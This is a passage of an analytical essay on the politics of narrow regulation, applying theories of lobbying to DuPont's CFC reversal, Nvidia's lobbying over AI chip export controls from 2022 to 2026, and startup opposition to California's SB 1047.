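An export control on AI chips mostly fits Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics. Everyone shares in any gain to national security, while a few firms lose sales. Wilson chose the name because a rule like this needs someone to take up the cause on behalf of people who are not paying attention.

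This part of the theory explains how a rule can pass when its costs fall on a few well-organised firms and nearly everyone who benefits is free riding. Followers of Olson had trouble explaining this, and some concluded that environmental laws must secretly benefit some industry, because citizens with a small stake each in clean air would never organise. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), rejected that as a general account. He pointed to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who never organised consumers on any scale. Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, the press spread the labels, and challengers used them at election time. After he had done this a few times, the threat of a bad label was enough to influence legislators. Environmental groups copied the method by publishing a "Dirty Dozen" of legislators with the worst environmental records.

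The House committee's unanimous vote for the Chip Security Act may partly reflect the same fear. Members who voted against it could easily be accused of letting smugglers supply China, and few voters would look into the industry's objections to the tracking requirement. If so, the bill's subject helped it more than its narrow scope did.

Melnick recounts Marver Bernstein's 1955 argument that regulatory laws come out of short bursts of public anger. The anger fades, but the regulator keeps dealing with the firms it regulates every day and eventually gives in to them. Melnick thought this too gloomy, since the Environmental Protection Agency had stayed adversarial for decades. But that agency had help from detailed statutes with strict deadlines, citizens' right to sue, and permanent advocacy groups with committed staff. Rules on specialised products seldom have this much support.

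Wilson's categories also assume that people know who will bear the costs. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of Wilson's book, reports the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will fall. This is a problem for narrow rules because a firm just below a threshold cannot be sure that the threshold will stay where it is, so it may act as though it already had something at stake. Wilson did not claim to have a complete theory, and he thought a single explanation of regulatory politics would be about as useful as a single explanation of disease.

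Lobbying also depends on whether a legislature or an agency makes the rule. An article in ProMarket criticises Stigler for treating the state as one body and for not separating laws that a legislature passes from rules that an agency writes. A firm that loses in Congress can still go to the agency, where the public pays less attention and the argument is about definitions and review policies. Narrow rules tend to be technical, so agencies settle much of their content, and a well-staffed company probably has more influence there than in a public vote.

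### Which firms actually lobby

Large firms lobby more than small ones. *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation* (Bombardini, 2008) attributes this to a fixed cost. Before a firm has any influence, it must hire a lobbyist or find out which legislators sit on the relevant committees, and this costs about the same regardless of the firm's size.

In the model above, a firm that chooses the best X gains (kV/2)² after paying for its lobbying, so it will not lobby if the fixed cost is larger than that. With k = 0.002 and a fixed cost of $4 million, the break-even loss is $2 billion. Each of the ten firms facing a loss of $1 billion would now do nothing, and their joint spending would fall from $1 million to zero. The fixed cost would barely affect the firm facing a loss of $10 billion.

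In Bombardini's version of Grossman and Helpman's theory of trade protection, the strength of an industry's lobby depends on the share of its output that comes from firms large enough to take part, so two industries of equal size can have very different influence. She tested this on American trade protection by matching companies' political contributions, from election records, to their financial accounts. Larger firms were more likely to contribute, and they gave more. Industries in which firms differed more in size received more protection from imports, even after controlling for the variables used in earlier tests of Grossman and Helpman's theory. Her version also accounted for more of the differences in protection between industries than the original did.

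These results fit Olson's remarks about unequal groups. His better-known claim, that the number of participants determines whether a group acts, has weaker support. *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005), an article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, describes the empirical support as poor even for the political activity of business, where the argument should work best. Stigler's own test, which examined when American states first licensed eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, also gave mixed results. He assumed that licensing protects the people already in a trade. Across all eleven, states licensed an occupation about 12 years earlier if its members all worked in large cities than if none did, which fits the idea that people who are close together organise more easily. The size of the occupation made no clear difference. The theory fitted individual occupations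 only loosely, and for embalmers, size and city concentration together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in dates.

The number of firms may predict so little partly because much lobbying is for a benefit to a single company, such as a contract, a licence or a tariff change on something that only it sells. In Song Kim's *Political Cleavages within Industry* (2017) makes this argument for trade policy. It finds that much of the variation in American tariffs lies within industries and not between them, which is hard to explain if whole industries do the lobbying.

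Kim's explanation is product differentiation, meaning how much a firm's product differs from its rivals'. If ten exporters sell identical steel bars, a lower foreign tariff helps all ten, so each can wait for the others to lobby. An exporter with a unique product gets nearly all the benefit of a tariff cut on that product, so it can't rely on others to lobby. Domestic producers also have less reason to object, because the import does not replace what they make. Kim tested this with data on lobbying by publicly traded American manufacturers. Productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, particularly when their products were highly differentiated. Highly differentiated products also had lower tariffs.

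This is probably the most useful finding for judging narrow rules, because a narrow rule often applies to a differentiated product. The features that let an official define a product precisely, such as unusually high performance, often also set it apart from its rivals. The H20 was an extreme case, since permission to sell it mattered to hardly any American seller except Nvidia.

Foreign operations also seem to increase lobbying. In the blog *The Price of Power*, Kalyanpur discusses work by Kim and Helen Milner, who followed every publicly traded American firm from 1999 to 2019 and compared firms that became multinational with firms that did not. Kalyanpur concludes from this and similar research that global operations and stakes in particular products now drive lobbying, whereas older accounts emphasized the conflict between exporting industries and those that compete with imports. Export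 controls fall on firms with large foreign sales.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from firms seeking tariffs, licences or market access. None of it measures how hard firms resist a new restriction, or compares narrow rules with broad ones that cost the same. It supports the claim that big firms with products of their own lobby more. We can only infer from this, though fairly directly, that a narrow rule meets more resistance.

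### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, offer a test because DuPont had a lot of money at stake in them but relied on them for only a small share of its revenue. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, was the world's largest producer, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

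DuPont resisted giving up CFCs for more than a decade, even though they were a small part of its business. It promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a health hazard, but then maintained that the evidence fell short. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to go further in 1980, producers and users formed an alliance to oppose the proposal, and DuPont soon scaled back its research on substitutes.

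The model helps explain why DuPont would oppose a rule on CFCs even though they brought in only two per cent of its revenue. That was still around $600 million a year, and DuPont made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States, so it stood to lose a lot of money from a rule and to gain a large part of any benefit from defeating one. CFCs' small share of its revenue mattered later, when it decided to leave the business.

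In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling severely every spring. In September 1986 the industry alliance and DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still rejected a complete phase-out. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut. Later that month a panel organised by NASA reported ozone losses over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

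The company reversed itself within weeks, with no new law or product in between, which suggests that the science mattered in its own right. The science also lowered V, the cost of a rule to a firm, which is the firm's profit without the rule minus its profit with it. As the evidence grew, continued production would have exposed DuPont to lawsuits and to the anger of people who bought its many other products, so it could expect less profit without a rule.

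DuPont's expected profit under a rule was rising. By 1986 it had concluded that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs. Customers would not switch while CFCs stayed cheap and legal, so DuPont needed a rule before it could sell the replacements. American producers also worried about foreign rivals. Other countries had kept using CFCs in spray cans after the 1978 American ban, and the producers feared that more American restrictions would hand the market to European firms. The Montreal Protocol limited their main competitors too.

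The protocol also appealed to American producers because a cap on output makes a product scarce and raises its price, while the cost of making it stays the same. Melnick, drawing on a study by Daniel McInnis, writes that they endorsed the protocol once they realised it could bring them windfall profits. He rejects the view of some economists that this proves industry was behind the ozone rules all along, since the producers joined the campaign late and Congress eventually taxed the windfall away. He compares such alliances to "Baptists and bootleggers", an image from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists want liquor shops closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same law because it shuts their competitors. The bootleggers are usually the junior partners, and a group that profits from a rule did not necessarily cause it.

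Nvidia seems unlikely to follow DuPont's path on chip controls. It earns nine-tenths of its profit from one segment, so it cannot give that segment up as DuPont gave up 2% of its sales. The controls create no demand for a safer, more expensive Nvidia product, since the weaker chips it designed for China earned less and later came under the controls themselves. The controls also restrict American technology without stopping Chinese companies from designing and selling their own chips, whereas the Montreal Protocol was tolerable to American CFC producers because it restricted their foreign competitors too.

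## How the chip industry lobbied on AI chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

The first controls on AI chips met little organised resistance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued them in October 2022 without a vote in Congress and took comments only afterwards, which American law allows for export controls. Companies therefore had no draft to oppose. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) said in a short statement that it understood the national security goal, and asked the government to apply the rules in a targeted way and work with other countries.

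The association hardened its position in July 2023, after learning that BIS planned to tighten the rules. It urged the Biden administration to wait until officials had worked with industry to establish whether the existing restrictions were narrow, clearly defined and coordinated with allies. The chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington that month to make their case. BIS tightened the controls in October.

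Nvidia, the company with by far the most to lose, reported spending less than $1 million a year on federal lobbying through 2024. That seems to fit the lobbying prediction, but there are two other explanations. BIS made the decision, so there was no bill to lobby against. Nvidia also protected its income by designing weaker chips for China that stayed under the limits, and it had more orders from elsewhere than it could fill, so the rule probably cost it little in the first two years.

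### Nvidia's lobbying budget

According to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026), Nvidia reported spending $4.97 million on lobbying in 2025. This was more than five times its 2024 total, but still small for a company of its size. It equalled about 12 minutes of Nvidia's revenue, which was $215.9 billion in its 2026 financial year. Meta, for comparison, reported spending about $24 million on lobbying in 2024.

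The $4.97 million figure comes from the quarterly reports that American companies with lobbyists must file with Congress. Each report gives one total for the quarter and lists the issues and bills the lobbyists worked on, but does not divide the money among them. The figure therefore covers everything Nvidia lobbied on, not only export controls. The reports also leave out much spending that can influence policy, including most advertising, donations to research institutes and campaigns to stir up voters.

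CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter had long sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, and CBS News reported that he helped direct lobbying there. Its sources said that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

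Pritchard compared the $10.5 million with the public filings and could not account for $3.7 million of it. Nvidia's own report covers $4.97 million of the remaining $6.8 million or so, and the other $1.8 million or so presumably comes from other organisations' reports. Adding these reports together can count the same money twice, because a company's total normally includes its payments to outside lobbying firms, which report the same payments as income. The $4.97 million is the more reliable figure. But if CBS News is right about Teter's role, part of Nvidia's influence went through an association that reports its spending under its own name.

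Even $10.5 million is far below the $100 million that the model in the previous section gives for a firm with $10 billion at stake. If Nvidia had that much at stake and stopped at about $5 million because spending more wasn't worthwhile, another $1 million would have lowered the chance of the rule by less than 0.01 percentage points. In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies in general spend so little on politics given how much governments can do for them.

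Nvidia's most effective lobbying probably cost almost nothing, because its chief executive could meet the president. For a company with that kind of access, low spending on lobbyists is not good evidence that it accepted the rule rather than resisted it.

### Losing and regaining the H20

Nvidia's access to the president did not at first prevent restrictions on its H20 chip. In early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Trump's club in Florida, and press reports soon said that the White House had shelved a plan to restrict the chip. On 14 April Nvidia announced that it and its partners would build up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States over four years. The next day the company disclosed that the government was requiring export licences for the H20 after all.

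Huang then campaigned in public. In Taipei in May, he called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, while Chinese rivals had gained customers and motivation. He met Trump again in July. A few days later, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

Trade negotiations were under way at the same time. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April, and American carmakers and weapons manufacturers were running short. Lutnick said in July that allowing H20 sales again was part of a deal over magnets. He also argued that Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology if the United States sold them its fourth-best chip. Nvidia had been making a similar argument for months.

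Nvidia lobbied Trump against the same restriction in April and July, failing the first time and succeeding the second. The main change in between was that Washington needed something from Beijing. But Trump could have offered China several concessions, and Nvidia's lobbying may have helped make this one his first choice.

As a condition of the licences, Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, agreed in August to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down. Chinese officials then discouraged their companies from buying the H20, so Nvidia gained much less from its victory than it had hoped.

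### The GAIN AI Act

The fight that autumn was over the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was its main champion. The bill would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips. Its supporters added it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than sixty years. The Senate and House each write a version, and negotiators from both then agree on a single text. A provision kept in that text becomes law with the rest, because few legislators will vote against the defence bill over one section.

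In a letter to congressional leaders on 5 September 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote that the bill would require export licence applicants to certify that no American buyer wanted the chips and that exporting them would not disrupt American supply. Without this certification, BIS would presume it should deny the licence.

The association said companies could not comply with this in practice. Any American buyer could block an export indefinitely just by expressing interest in the chips. Many advanced chips are made to order and take months to produce, so ordinary production time could count as a backlog of unmet American demand. Companies would also have to publish information about their prices and customers, which the association said would raise antitrust problems. Even moving chips between a company's own offices in different countries could require the certificate.

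The SIA also objected to the bill's scope. It said the bill would extend controls to chips that did not need a licence, such as those in game consoles, and to more than 140 additional countries. The bill would also write into law performance thresholds that the association already considered out of date. The letter called this an "unprecedented expansion in scope and intent of export controls".

If the SIA read the text correctly, the GAIN AI Act was narrow only in name. It still mostly targeted advanced AI chips, but it would have affected sales to most of the world and cost Nvidia far more than the controls on China. The SIA's opposition would then fit the lobbying prediction, since the industry fought hardest against the broader rule. But the SIA also had an interest in describing the bill as broad, and later press accounts gave it a much smaller reach. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying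 Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story from December, said the bill would put American customers ahead of buyers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

Supporters presented the bill as modest. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reported their argument that it would relieve shortages at home and help American companies innovate. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, backed the bill, according to Transport Topics. Nvidia therefore faced opposition from buyers who would get chips sooner, as well as from security hawks and AI safety groups, who sought benefits that would be spread across the whole country. In Wilson's terms, the dispute had moved from entrepreneurial politics towards interest-group politics.

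The main dispute over the merits of the GAIN AI Act was whether American buyers were short of chips. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers in order to serve foreign ones. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, quoted a White House science official who had said in July that there were more than enough chips. Howell argued that the bill was therefore protectionist. He said it would restrict older chips that posed no security threat, and that the licensing paperwork could delay deliveries to both American and foreign customers.

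The Senate passed its defence bill on 9 October with the GAIN AI Act included. The House version had nothing comparable, so the negotiators had to decide whether to keep the measure. The White House lobbied against it. Huang came to Washington on 3 December and met Speaker Mike Johnson, and the same day Bloomberg reported that the negotiators had left the measure out.

Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) probably gives Nvidia too much credit in its headline. Only one chamber had passed the provision, which made it easy to remove, and the president's staff opposed it. Opposing a bill is also easier than passing one, since opponents need to persuade only one of the people whose agreement it requires. Nvidia had the White House on its side and may not have needed anyone else.

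### The H200 and the 25% payment

Five days later, on 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was much more powerful than the H20 and better than any Chinese chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Trump had earlier suggested that he might allow a weakened Blackwell, but key members of his cabinet opposed it.

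When BIS wrote the policy into its rules in January 2026, it borrowed from the GAIN AI Act, the bill that Nvidia had just defeated. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply and that sales to China would not delay American orders. For each chip, they could sell China at most half as much computing power as they sold to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips. Nvidia could accept these terms far more easily than the bill's, because they applied only to sales it could not previously make and did not let American buyers block a shipment by asking for the chips.

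The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the export control statute forbids BIS to charge a fee for licence applications, so the administration collected the money through an import tariff. In January 2026 it imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, with exemptions for chips that stayed there for uses such as American data centres. The H200 is made in Taiwan, but the tests took place in the United States, so chips bound for China had to enter the country first and were subject to the tariff.

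The payment gave the government a financial reason to approve sales. Previously, refusing a licence cost the Treasury little. Huang has reported an average price of $25,000 for the H100 and H200. A 25% share of that is $6,250 a chip, so selling about 31,000 chips would bring in as much as BIS's 2024 budget of $191 million. Neither BIS nor the officials who review licences receive any of the money, but those officials answer to a president who negotiated the percentage himself and has presented it as a win for taxpayers.

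The arrangement also weakened the public case for the controls. A payment to the Treasury does not make the H200 any safer to sell to China, and if the chip was already safe enough to sell, there was no security reason to restrict it. Officials can reply that the policy balances a modest risk against several benefits, including revenue. That reply is coherent, but it makes the restriction look negotiable, which gives companies and foreign governments a reason to keep bargaining.

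The payment made each sale less valuable to Nvidia. Its compute and networking segment earns an operating profit of about 67% of revenue. If H200 sales to China earned the same margin, giving up 25% of revenue would cut the profit by 37%. In the model, spending rises with the square of the amount at stake, so Nvidia would spend about 60% less defending these sales than if it kept all the revenue. But the government would now have its own financial interest in continued sales.

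In practice the payment has hardly mattered. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China. Beijing restricted purchases because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under its licences, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced products in China in its latest quarter. BIS also extended the controls to remote access in November despite the prospect of revenue. The payment may still affect decisions if Chinese demand recovers, but there is no sign yet that it has done much to loosen the controls.

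### The bills of 2026

The H200 decision annoyed legislators in Trump's own party. On 19 December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compared its approach to congressional oversight of arms sales. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before allowing an adversary to buy any chip at least as capable as the H20, and would give Congress 30 days to object.

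Congress has never used that power to block an arms sale. It would have to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The procedure does force the administration to defend each sale in public, which may have been the main reason supporters wanted the bill. Mast's committee approved the bill in January by 42 votes to 2, even though David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had publicly attacked it.

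The same committee approved the Chip Security Act in March. The SIA opposed its tracking requirements, but Newsroom America reported that Nvidia had privately told a lawmaker that tracking could work. Nvidia had been much more hostile the previous summer, when Chinese regulators cited American proposals to track chips and summoned the company to explain whether the H20 contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia replied that its chips had no such functions and should never have them. A tracking law worried the company partly because it might frighten off foreign buyers, including those who would never smuggle chips.

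No public evidence explains why the SIA's public answer differed from Nvidia's private one. The SIA may have written its March letter on behalf of members that would bear the cost of tracking without earning much from AI chips. Nvidia might also have preferred to let its trade association make an objection it didn't want to make itself.

In July 2026, congressional leaders moved to add three measures to the defence bill for fiscal 2027: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make advanced chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move as a new escalation in the technology rivalry. The House approved its version of the bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

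Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by September the two companies were urging the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. The same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act. In late October White House officials sent congressional staff their comments on the measures, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*.

This time the approach did not remove them. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last legislator whose agreement the measures needed. On 3 December he signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 4 December the negotiators had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Faisal describes the measures as follows:

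- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** bars sales of chips in Blackwell's class to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- **Chip Security Act:** directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
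- **MATCH Act:** restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and gives allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

The terms of several bills have become easier for industry. The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act required each chip's location to be verified, but a company could now comply by monitoring its inventory. The MATCH Act would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators changed the ban to a requirement for US permission. The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act applies to chips that the administration was already refusing to license, so it would cost Nvidia little at first. It would mainly stop Trump from offering those chips in negotiations during the next 18 months.

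These changes may be the main effect of lobbying in 2026. Nobody has shown that Nvidia or the SIA caused any of them, and negotiators soften bills for many reasons, including objections from allied governments. Still, a company that cannot stop a bill has good reason to try to change its details, which few voters follow.

### The hearing of 3 December

Scott announced his support shortly before he opened a hearing on export controls with Huang as the witness. The subject had become a priority in Congress again after reports about Huang's private life raised security concerns. Huang had lost his post as chief executive after those reports and then regained it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The senators spent much of their time on the wider question of whether Nvidia had done enough to keep its chips out of China.

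Scott said his committee was concerned about smuggling, sales through intermediaries in third countries, and remote access. In his opening statement, he promised that the committee would find out who had known what and when (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security and asked why the government had let him. She supports all three measures in the defence bill.

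Huang told the committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia had previously played down the problem, and his admission strengthened the case for the Chip Security Act. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and was improving its safeguards. Three days earlier, the company had taken a voluntary step towards part of what the bill would make compulsory. It announced that it would require specialised cloud-computing customers outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

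According to Faisal, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, and asked how he could now say he was for it. Huang said he did not recall the comment. The $5 million closely matches Nvidia's total federal lobbying spending for 2025, so Banks seems to have attributed a whole year's spending to one bill.

The hearing also showed how close Nvidia was to the administration. Huang said that Trump had called him twice while he was out of his post, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees had already opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings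 with Nvidia (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*).

Nvidia's closeness to the administration had been its greatest political asset, but by December it was also a liability, because legislators who wanted to restrict the administration's freedom to approve sales could cite it as their reason.

### Lobbying or trade policy?

Nvidia's position hardly changed until late 2026. It wanted to sell more advanced chips to more countries. The government's decisions varied a great deal, so they must have depended largely on something other than Nvidia's position.

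| Decision | What Nvidia wanted | What the administration wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022 and October 2023 | Looser rules | Controls | Controls took effect |
| H20, April 2025 | Continued sales | Restriction | Sales stopped |
| H20, July 2025 | Renewed sales | A trade deal with China | Sales allowed, later with a 15% payment |
| GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | Removal | Removal | Removed from the defence bill |
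| H200, December 2025 | Sales | Sales, with a payment | Sales allowed, with a 25% payment |
| Blackwell for China, 2025 | Sales | Divided, with key cabinet members opposed | Sales not allowed |
| Three measures in the 2027 defence bill | Removal or softening in September | Sent comments to Congress | Agreed by negotiators, not yet law |

In the first six rows, Nvidia got what it wanted only when the administration wanted the same thing. Lobbying may still have mattered, because Nvidia lobbied the administration too, and its arguments may have shaped what officials wanted. But the reasons officials gave in public were mostly about the country's position in trade and technology. Howell's commentary quotes Sacks asking of each proposed control whether it would help American technology "dominate the world" and what would maximise market share. An official with that aim would oppose the GAIN AI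 Act even if Nvidia had not lobbied.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, rather than changing politicians' minds or buying their votes. Lobbyists supply information, arguments and staff work so that these allies can do more. This fits Nvidia's record better than persuasion or vote-buying does. The company could do little with the Biden administration, which disagreed with it, and could do a lot with Trump's advisers, who had their own reasons to sell chips. The theory would also explain why Nvidia's lobbying spending rose so sharply in 2025, when it gained allies it could help.

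The controls' narrow scope may not have reduced the industry's resistance between 2022 and 2026. They covered a product that makes up a few of every 100,000 chips, but the company that sells most of them multiplied its lobbying spending, secured the president's help and defeated a bill that had passed the Senate. The SIA, whose members mostly sell other things, sided with it against both the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act. This is roughly what the theory in the previous section predicts for a rule whose costs fall on one very large firm.

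The controls can also be read as evidence that narrow rules are easier to keep than broad ones. They have lasted even though they hit Nvidia, the industry's most valuable company, which still cannot sell its best chips to China four years later. They now also cover memory, equipment and remote access. The narrower restrictions on China survived two administrations of different parties, while the two broadest measures, the AI Diffusion Rule and the GAIN AI Act, both failed.

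The comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth, because the measures also differed in other ways. The AI Diffusion Rule and the GAIN AI Act restricted sales to friendly countries that the Trump administration wanted to supply, so it had reason to oppose them regardless of how many products they covered. The controls on China had support from security hawks in both parties from the start. They also survived partly because Beijing declined to buy the chips that Washington was willing to sell. If Chinese companies had ordered H200s in large numbers, the US government would have collected billions of dollars and the controls would look much weaker.

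On balance, the record weakens the lobbying prediction more than it weakens the idea that narrow controls can last. Nvidia resisted strongly, and there is no sign that it resisted less because the controls covered so few products. Narrowness may have limited who joined in, however. Outside the fight over the GAIN AI Act, whose scope alarmed the SIA, most of the public campaign came from Nvidia and AMD, and legislators could vote for a restriction on China without hearing from many other employers in their districts. That benefit is smaller than the lobbying prediction implies, and it depends on companies outside the rule believing that it will not be extended to them.

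## Why firms the rule does not cover oppose it or support it

The Semiconductor Industry Association sided with Nvidia against two bills, although its members mostly sell other products. This conflicts with the lobbying prediction, which assumes that firms outside a narrow rule will not take sides because they have no licence to apply for and no product to withdraw. American state laws on AI models offer a better test because they apply to a few developers in an industry of thousands of companies, and several states have considered similar bills within three years.

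### What an uncovered firm has at stake

A firm outside a rule may expect to come under it later. The government could lower the threshold, the firm's own product could grow past it, or legislators could copy the first law and widen it. The firm's expected loss is the chance of being covered times the cost of being covered, so a 10% chance of a $20 million cost is an expected loss of $2 million. Few startups would hire a lobbyist for that. But a fund that owns a tenth of each of 500 such startups has an expected loss of $100 million, fifty times that of any one startup, and has much less reason to free ride.

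Some firms outside the rule buy from the firms it covers. They may oppose the rule because a supplier could pass on its costs or withdraw a product. They may also support it because they want the supplier restrained, as Microsoft and Amazon did when they backed the GAIN AI Act against Nvidia.

Some firms take part in the debate over a rule only through their trade association. Large members usually pay the association's highest dues and would hurt it most by leaving, while a small member that disagrees gains little by arguing. An association can therefore oppose a rule on behalf of hundreds of firms when only a few of them care about it.

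Finally, a rule can give a firm an advantage over its competitors. Bruce Yandle, who introduced the image of bootleggers and Baptists in 1983, argued that a regulation lasts when it is supported both by people who profit from it (the bootleggers) and by people who favor it on moral grounds (the Baptists). The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for what the bootleggers want.

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in the same year that a firm can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs, if the market price rises by more than its average cost. Suppose a large firm and many small rivals sell subscriptions at $20 a month, and the small firms' costs determine the price. A new rule costs the large firm $1 per subscription and its rivals $4, because the small firms spread the same paperwork over fewer customers. If the price rises to $23, the large firm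 earns $2 more on every subscription it keeps.

A size threshold reverses this. If the rule exempts the small rivals, their costs stay the same, the price hardly changes, and the large firm pays the extra dollar itself. Firms just below the threshold gain an advantage, so they ought to support a narrow rule on their larger competitors.

### Who opposed California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was such a rule. It applied to an AI model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A company that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on new data, became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

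The bill covered no firms when legislators debated it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said it targeted models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". Senator Scott Wiener's office expected the duties to fall on a "handful of extremely large AI developers" and said startups would have no new obligations.

The duties were substantial. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents. Under the June 2024 version, a first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. That maximum would be about $10 million or more for any covered model.

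Large developers, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, opposed the bill. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), Meta wrote that it would deter innovation, and Google wrote that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. But much of the public campaign against it came from companies that the bill did not cover. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter with Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, warning that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech".

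The venture capital industry's trade association, the NVCA (2024), counted more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised money since 2020. Even if every signatory ran one of them, about 97% of the startups did not sign, so the behaviour of most uncovered firms largely fits the lobbying prediction. The few that signed were enough to make opposition heard, because signing a letter takes almost no effort and Y Combinator had done the organising. Legislators heard that startups opposed the bill, without any count of those that had said nothing.

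Opponents argued that the thresholds were arbitrary and would shift. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that from 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the dollar amounts. A startup with less than $100 million to spend on a training run would therefore have stayed exempt unless legislators amended the law. But a venture fund raised in 2024 could still own its startups in the late 2030s, when some might be training models that expensive. In asking for a veto, the NVCA noted that venture funds generally last ten to fifteen years and cited regulatory uncertainty among its concerns.

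Some of the fear had little to do with what the bill required. Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that the crime in question was perjury, which means knowingly lying under oath.

The startups' best argument was that the bill might make them lose access to the best free models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, which let other companies adapt them for free. Under SB 1047, a startup that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties, but before releasing a model, its original developer had to assess what other people's modifications could do. The exemption left the responsibility with Meta, which could not recall weights once it had published them and might decide to stop publishing its largest models. The Assembly committee answered that developers would only have to be able to shut down copies they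 controlled. That addressed the fear of a hidden off switch, but not the fear that free models would become less capable.

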